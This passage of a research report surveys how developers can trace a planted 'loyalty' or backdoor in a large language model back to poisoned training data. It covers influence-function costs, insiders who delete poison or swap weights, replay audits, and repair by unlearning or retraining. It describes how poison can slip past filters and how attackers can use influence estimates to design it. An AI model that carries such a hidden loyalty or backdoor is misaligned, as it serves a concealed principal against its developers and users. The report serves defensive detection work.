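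Because retraining Apertus-70B many times would have been too expensive, Li and colleagues gave the finished model one more training step on the top-ranked examples for each query and measured how much more likely the response became. The probability rose by 0.39% with LoRIF's examples and 0.18% with LoGra's, although LoRIF used less storage. This test shows that the examples can teach the response, but not that the model originally learned it from them, since training on a document the model had never seen could also make the response more likely.

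LoRIF's main benefit for an investigator is this better use of storage. On Apertus-70B, its less demanding setting took about six hours longer to prepare than LoGra. It answered queries faster, but making up the extra time would take 25 batches of 1,000 queries, more than most investigations would run.

### Using fewer layers or a smaller model

Running the backward pass through only the last few blocks saves most of its computation, though the forward pass still has to run through the whole network. Reddy and colleagues tested how many blocks they needed by predicting which mathematics questions a model would newly answer correctly after training. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and six or eight added little. These are modest scores on a test of mathematical skill, so they don't establish that the last four blocks are enough to trace a loyalty.

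The investigator can save much more computation by computing the gradients on a small stand-in model and using the ranking for the large one. A model with 600 million parameters needs less than 1% of the computation of one with 70 billion. Reddy and colleagues used a Qwen model of that size for Tulu 3, and the resulting filter also helped Llama 3.1 8B, which is 13 times as large. But on the mathematics test, they found that shrinking the model lost too much accuracy.

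An off-the-shelf small model would probably fail as a stand-in for tracing a loyalty, because gradients linked insecure code to harmful answers mostly after the models had trained on that code. The investigator should therefore first train the small model on the suspected data and check that it becomes disloyal. In Lamerton and Roger's study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty as often as the 32-billion-parameter one. But a loyalty that requires more planning might never appear in a small model. Even if it did, the small and large models might have learned it mainly from different examples, as the models trained on bad advice did.

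### Searching only some of the documents

An investigator can also use a fast text search to choose 10,000 documents out of ten billion, and compute gradients only for those. This cuts the gradient computation by a factor of a million, but attribution then can't find any poison that the text search missed. In *DATE-LM*'s test on facts, keyword search found about half as many relevant documents as gradient cosine similarity did, so a gradient method limited to the keyword results would have missed at least half of the relevant documents it found without that limit. A longer shortlist would miss fewer, but no reasonable length would help with lists of numbers that teach a preference without mentioning it.

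The fast activation-based shortcuts that Kowal and colleagues tested are a better first filter when the wording differs but the meaning is similar. However, they still need a forward pass over every document, which takes about a third of the computation of a full gradient.

To compare sources, a random sample may be enough. Scoring 1,000 documents from each of 1,000 websites or vendors would take no more compute than scoring a post-training dataset. This could reveal a source whose documents were mostly poison, but it would probably miss a small attack. If an attacker hid 250 documents among ten billion, even a 1% sample would contain only two or three of them on average.

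Bergson can also speed up each query by looking up approximate nearest neighbors among the stored gradients instead of comparing the query with every one. This avoids filtering by wording, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to produce the gradients.

### Saving gradients during training

Computing the gradients takes the least extra compute during training, when the developer is already doing most of the necessary computation. Quirke and colleagues estimate that Bergson's tool for saving them adds 17% to the running time. If that figure held for a large pretraining run, saving the gradients would avoid an extra pass that takes about as much compute as the run itself. The saved gradients would also come from when the model was still learning each example, before the low-loss penalty had shrunk them.

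The developer has to decide to save gradients during training, before anyone suspects a loyalty. The developer also has to compress the gradients as they are computed, because the full ones would be far too large to keep. The model changes throughout training, so the investigator would need saved checkpoints on which to compute matching query gradients, as TracIn does.

Differentiating through the full training run needs even more preparation, because MAGIC has to return to earlier states of the model. Bergson offers two ways to do this. One saves few states but repeats much of the computation. The other avoids the extra repetition by saving a number of states that grows with the square root of the number of training steps. For 10,000 steps, it saves roughly 100 states. With AdamW, each state of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 840 GB at four bytes per number, so 100 states take about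 84 TB.

Attribution takes far less compute when only an adapter is trained. Quirke and colleagues ran MAGIC on a seven-billion-parameter model and 130 million tokens, mostly about hazardous biology, to find the tokens from which the model had learned the subject. When they retrained without the 10% of tokens MAGIC ranked highest, the model's loss on biology questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is encouraging for investigating a short fine-tuning run, but 130 million tokens is less than 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set.

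### The largest published searches

Apertus-70B appears to be the largest model on which anyone has published a full search of a training dataset with influence functions. Grosse and colleagues set the previous record in 2023 with a 52-billion-parameter model, but they searched only part of its pretraining data. Quirke and colleagues have also run plain gradient comparisons on a 72-billion-parameter model, on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, but only to test what the software could handle, not to trace a behavior. On the same machine, EK-FAC ran on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

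Chang and colleagues searched the largest dataset, but for a smaller model. They used TrackStar to search more than 160 billion tokens of pretraining text for the sources of an eight-billion-parameter model's answers, without first choosing a shortlist. That is over 80 times as much text as in the Apertus search, but only about 1% of 15 trillion tokens. No published search covers the full pretraining data of a 70-billion-parameter model, and Li and colleagues list a test at that scale as future work.

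### What AI companies have used in real investigations

As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have published a case of using influence scores to trace a fault in one of its released models. The companies describe using simpler methods.

The case most like a loyalty involved an early version of Claude Opus 4. When researchers asked about animal welfare in a certain format, the model sometimes cited instructions to avoid supporting it, though the prompt contained no such instructions. They came from a fictional scenario in earlier research, in which Anthropic had a corporate partner called Jones Foods. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says it believes the model picked them up from training on many transcripts released with that research. The name Jones Foods was unusual enough to point to the source without influence scores.

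According to the Claude 4 system card, which Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic mostly eliminated this behavior by adding training examples that paired the research prompts with responses based on an older, unaffected model. It did not remove the transcripts and retrain from the start. Anthropic also began putting machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes, so developers can exclude those transcripts from future training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 still sometimes mentioned the Jones Foods instructions but never followed them.

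The Opus 4.6 system card also lists the methods that Anthropic used repeatedly to investigate the model. One of them, the "attribution graph", traces how features inside the model lead to a response, but it doesn't identify training data. The others examine activations or sample the model's text. Another Anthropic system card has a section on training-data review, but people or language models can do this kind of review by reading the data, without computing influence scores.

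OpenAI likewise found mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data by searching for words. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI then removed the reward that had favored the creatures and filtered the training data for creature words.

Both faults came with distinctive words, so these cases are weak evidence about whether a company would need attribution to trace a loyalty. A loyalty's only distinctive word may be the principal's name, which also appears in thousands of harmless documents.

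Goodfire, an outside company, came closest to a real investigation with attribution when it traced OLMo 2's harmful compliance to the model's preference data. It relied on published data and intermediate checkpoints, and for most leading models only the developer has both.

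## What a ranking can prove when the records may be incomplete

A developer's archive of training data is useful to an investigator only if it contains the data the model was trained on. An insider who can poison a dataset may also be able to delete the poisoned examples after training, or train the model on them without saving them in the archive. An attribution method would then score every example except the poisoned ones. Banerjee and Aarne consider executives a particular risk, because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

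### Three levels of protection

In January 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought described three situations an AI company might be in. In all three, the company audits its finished models for misalignment. The situations differ in whether the company can prevent someone from swapping a deployed model for another, and whether it tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way. The last column of the table adds what each situation would mean for attribution.

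| Davidson's label | Prevents model swaps | Tracks all training data | What attribution can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Score everything that trained the model |
| Plan B | Yes | No | Find poison that is still in the archive, but not rule out poison that is missing from it |
| Plan C | No | No | Possibly nothing, because the deployed model may not come from the archived data |

Davidson suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C. He thought they would more likely than not reach Plan A before poisoning could cause a catastrophe, because AI would have sped up the engineering work by then. If superhuman AI arrived within a few years, he thought companies would most likely settle for Plan B, which he didn't expect to be enough in the long run. These are one researcher's guesses, from what Forethought labels a rough research note.

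Attribution could still succeed under Plan B, because an insider who can add data may not be able to erase it. But the evidence that people can find poison in a dataset comes from easier conditions. Lamerton and Roger call dataset monitoring a primary line of defense, but their monitor sampled the actual training set.

### What a complete record would contain

Banerjee and Aarne list three tools for auditing training data: data attribution, filters that remove poison before training, and tests for messages hidden in innocent-looking text. They use a calculation to show why filters alone won't be enough. Suppose a model trains on 100 trillion tokens and a filter catches 99.9% of the poison. An attacker who needed 250 documents, or about 287,000 tokens, to get through would have to insert a thousand times as much. Those 287 million tokens would still be only 0.0003% of the training data.

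Banerjee and Aarne therefore name a second line of work as an open problem, which is whether defenders who know what bad behavior they are looking for can reliably find the examples that caused it. They expect this to be easier than filtering out every kind of poison, because there may be only a small number of catastrophically bad behaviors to search for.

Such a search needs trustworthy records. Banerjee and Aarne propose storage where nobody can overwrite a file, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and copies in different places. They would also have developers regularly recompute each file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. A separate log would list every filter and edit applied to the data. Developers would record the address and collection time of each web page, and the model that wrote each synthetic example. Knowing the model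 would help with poison such as the number lists that pass on a preference, since that effect mostly occurs between models with the same base. Developers would also check data from outside vendors more closely.

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these measures would slow developers down. The measures are also limited because a hash can show that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that training used that file and nothing else.

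### Changes that leave no guilty example

Even a complete archive can't explain a loyalty that didn't come from the training data. Someone may have edited the parameters, changed the training code, altered the system prompt (which could supply the trigger for a backdoor), or replaced the approved weights with those of a disloyal model trained elsewhere.

An investigator should check whether the model's weights or prompt have been swapped before computing any influence scores. This takes little effort if the developer kept a hash of the approved weights and a copy of the approved prompt, because the investigator only has to compare them with what is running. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking deployed models this way regularly. They note that the check is much harder during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with.

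### A ranking always has a top

If the poison is missing from the archive, ranking the remaining examples by influence score will still put one of them first. For example, the model with training targets 0, 0, 0 and 4 predicts 1, and only the 4 raises its prediction above 0. If someone deletes the 4 from the archive, only the three zeros are left to rank. Each has an influence of −1, so they take the top three places in a search for whatever raised the prediction, even though all three lowered it.

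In this example, the sum of the scores would reveal the deletion. The scores for all four targets add up to zero, because training stopped where the gradients balanced, but the scores for the three zeros left after the deletion add up to −3. This check would be unreliable for a language model, because developers stop training before the gradients balance, so the scores wouldn't add up to zero even with a complete log.

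In a large dataset, some innocent examples will have scores that look extreme. If the scores of a million innocent examples followed a bell curve, the top hundred would all be more than 3.7 standard deviations above the average. An investigator therefore needs a baseline to compare the ranking with.

The investigator can compare the ranking for the suspected principal with those for control principals, which show how much of the list is ordinary material about any prominent person. The investigator can also run the same query over the same data on a model known to be clean. An encyclopedia entry about the suspected principal should rank high on both models, while poison should rank high mainly on the model that learned from it. Reddy and colleagues found this pattern with insecure code. But Paulo and colleagues found that rankings also vary somewhat between models that differ only in their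 random seed, so the investigator should use several clean models and check whether the suspected model differs from them more than they differ from each other.

If nothing stands out in the ranking, the log may not contain the poison, or the method may have missed it. To tell these apart, the developer can plant a harmless test loyalty in a copy of the data, train a research model on it, and check whether the method finds the planted examples. If it does, finding nothing for the suspected loyalty is stronger evidence that the log contains no similar poison.

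### Retraining from the log

A more direct check is to train a new model on exactly what the log contains. If the loyalty comes back, the log contains enough to cause it, and it makes sense to search there. Some poison may still be missing from the log, because the recorded part could be enough to cause the loyalty on its own. If the loyalty doesn't come back, the cause is probably something the log leaves out.

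One run isn't enough to show this, because the result can depend heavily on the random seed, as it did in Nautiyal's experiments. Suppose the complete data would produce the loyalty in half of all runs. A single run without the loyalty would mean little, but five runs in a row would all lack it only 3% of the time. If the share were 80% instead of half, two runs without the loyalty would be nearly as convincing as those five. The developer can't know the true share, but the test loyalty gives a rough idea of how often a loyalty survives a change of seed.

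Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much to repeat several times, so a developer would usually start from a saved checkpoint and repeat one stage. The result applies only to that stage, and it depends on the checkpoint being genuine. If an insider had already tampered with the checkpoint, the loyalty would come back even if the later data were clean.

### Replaying the original run

Retraining with new seeds gives statistical evidence about whether the records are complete. Replaying the original run with the same seeds and data order could give a definite answer, because any undeclared data would lead to different parameters. In practice, computers round numbers, and different hardware rounds them in different orders, so even a replay with complete records doesn't match exactly.

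*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) works around this by allowing a margin of error. An auditor receives the declared data and a series of checkpoints, retrains the model from each checkpoint to the next, and measures how far the result is from the developer's version. In a test on GPT-2, this exposed undeclared computer code that made up 5% of one segment's data. A second test, which needs less computation, checks whether the model has briefly memorized the declared data. It missed the code because the auditor didn't know to look for it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't cover small edits to the parameters or small additions to the data, including the few examples that could insert a backdoor. The methods also don't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance.

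Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the margin of error by training a 1.6-billion-parameter model with software that fixes the order of every calculation. Anyone can replay any of its 80,957 pretraining steps on ordinary hardware and should get identical parameters. If the training used even a little undeclared data, the parameters should not match. Training took about five times as long as it would have with standard optimized software.

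An auditor also has to replay the steps where undeclared data entered. If there were 100 such steps, replaying a random 1% of the run would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but if there were only one, the chance would be 1%. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to cover the whole run between them.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to companies that fine-tune models for customers. The company must seal its records before it learns which steps the auditor will replay. On a seven-billion-parameter model, the auditor's random sample included a falsely reported step, and the replay exposed it. Preparing for such audits made training 13 to 50% slower. Xia and colleagues exclude poison that the company recorded properly, because a replay of the poisoned step would match the record.

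Replay and attribution therefore help against different attacks. A replay can establish that the log matches the data used to train the model, and attribution can then search the log for poison. An insider who knows that someone will replay the run has to leave the poison in the log, where a search might find it.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a kind of record that takes less computation to produce. The software adds a signed entry for each training step to a list that nobody can edit afterwards, and it replays a few randomly chosen steps. On a model with two billion parameters, it added at most 19% to the running time. Anyone with access to the record can then check whether a particular document was in the training data. For instance, if security staff found a file of suspicious examples on an employee's computer, they could learn whether the model had trained on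 it. The practical version works only if the person running the training can't tamper with the program that signs the entries, which is a lot to assume about an insider who controls the machines.

None of these systems has been tried on a frontier-size model. The largest model in any of the experiments had 14 billion parameters.

### From cause to intent

If the log is complete, and the loyalty returns when the developer retrains on all of the logged data but not when the developer leaves out one contributor's batch, that is strong evidence that the batch helped cause the loyalty. The contributor may still be innocent. Someone else may have used the contributor's account or changed the examples after they arrived. The contributor may have collected answers from an existing model without knowing that it was disloyal. Or the examples may have been harmless in their original setting, like the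 research transcripts that led an early version of Claude Opus 4 to cite instructions from a fictional company.

Banerjee and Aarne's records would help with some of these possibilities. If the hash of a stored example differs from the hash taken when it arrived, the investigator should be able to find out who changed it from the log of edits. If an example is synthetic, the investigator could use its recorded source to trace it to an earlier model, and may need to search that model's training data too. A false statement about where the data came from, an attempt to avoid review, or a deleted entry in the access log would be better evidence of intent. *Infusion*, by Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, demonstrates that attackers can also use influence estimates to design poison.

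An investigator should also consider how many innocent people the method would flag. Suppose one of 1,000 contributors is guilty, and the method flags a guilty contributor 90% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time. It would flag about 20 innocent people, so anyone on the list would have about a 4% chance of being the culprit. If the culprit's data never reached the log, everyone on the list would be innocent. The ranking can justify a closer look at someone's data, but disciplinary action needs other evidence.

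### Repairing the model

A developer that has found some of the poisoned examples can retrain the model without them. The alternative is machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model to remove the effect of chosen examples and needs much less computing power.

Researchers normally judge unlearning by how closely the result matches a model retrained without the unwanted data. This standard is unreliable for poison, because any poison that nobody identified stays in the training set. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) manipulated 1% of a training set and found that retraining didn't remove the effects even when they left out 80% of the manipulated examples.

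Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), an unlearning method that weakens the parameters that matter most for the flagged examples, did better on a simple attack. It removed BadNet's image-patch backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poison, presumably because the other 90% relied on the same parameters. But SSD failed completely on an attack that confused two classes of image, and it made the model noticeably less accurate. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a version that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.7% to 1.4%. A loyalty might be harder to remove this way than a patch backdoor, because it probably shares parameters with the model's ordinary knowledge of the principal.

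Unlearning can fail even when the developer has identified every poisoned example. Pawelczyk et al. (2025) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that current methods offer limited benefit over retraining. *Position* (2026), which critiques how researchers use the word "unlearning", cites their experiments as a test of whether a method removes the data's influence or only stops a model from repeating the data.

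Wrongly flagged examples can also cause unlearning to reduce a model's accuracy. Li and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on the images that Δ-Influence had flagged, most of which were clean. SSD and SCRUB removed the poison's effect but lost a lot of accuracy, and a third method didn't remove the effect. The fourth, which continues training on the unflagged data, worked about as well as retraining and took less computation. A developer with an imprecise ranking might therefore try this method first, though the tests used small image classifiers.

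Evidence is mixed on whether later training removes backdoors from language models. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data removed its backdoors, even though that data never mentioned the trigger. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors could survive safety training. The 2025 paper suggests that the difference may depend on how closely the backdoor resembled the later training data, but neither study involved a loyalty.

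After any repair short of retraining, the developer should check whether the loyalty is gone or just harder to bring out. Ordinary audits are poor at this, since they rarely revealed the loyalty Lamerton and Roger studied in the first place. Kane and colleagues' brief-retraining test might do better. If the repaired model picks up the loyalty faster than a clean one, some of it has probably survived.

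Retraining is safer if the developer leaves out every batch from a suspected source, including low-scoring examples, and starts from a checkpoint that predates all of those batches. If the poison was never in the log, the models the developer retrained from the log to test for the loyalty didn't learn it, so one of them may already serve as a replacement. The developer would still have to find out how the unrecorded data got in, or the next training run could be poisoned the same way.
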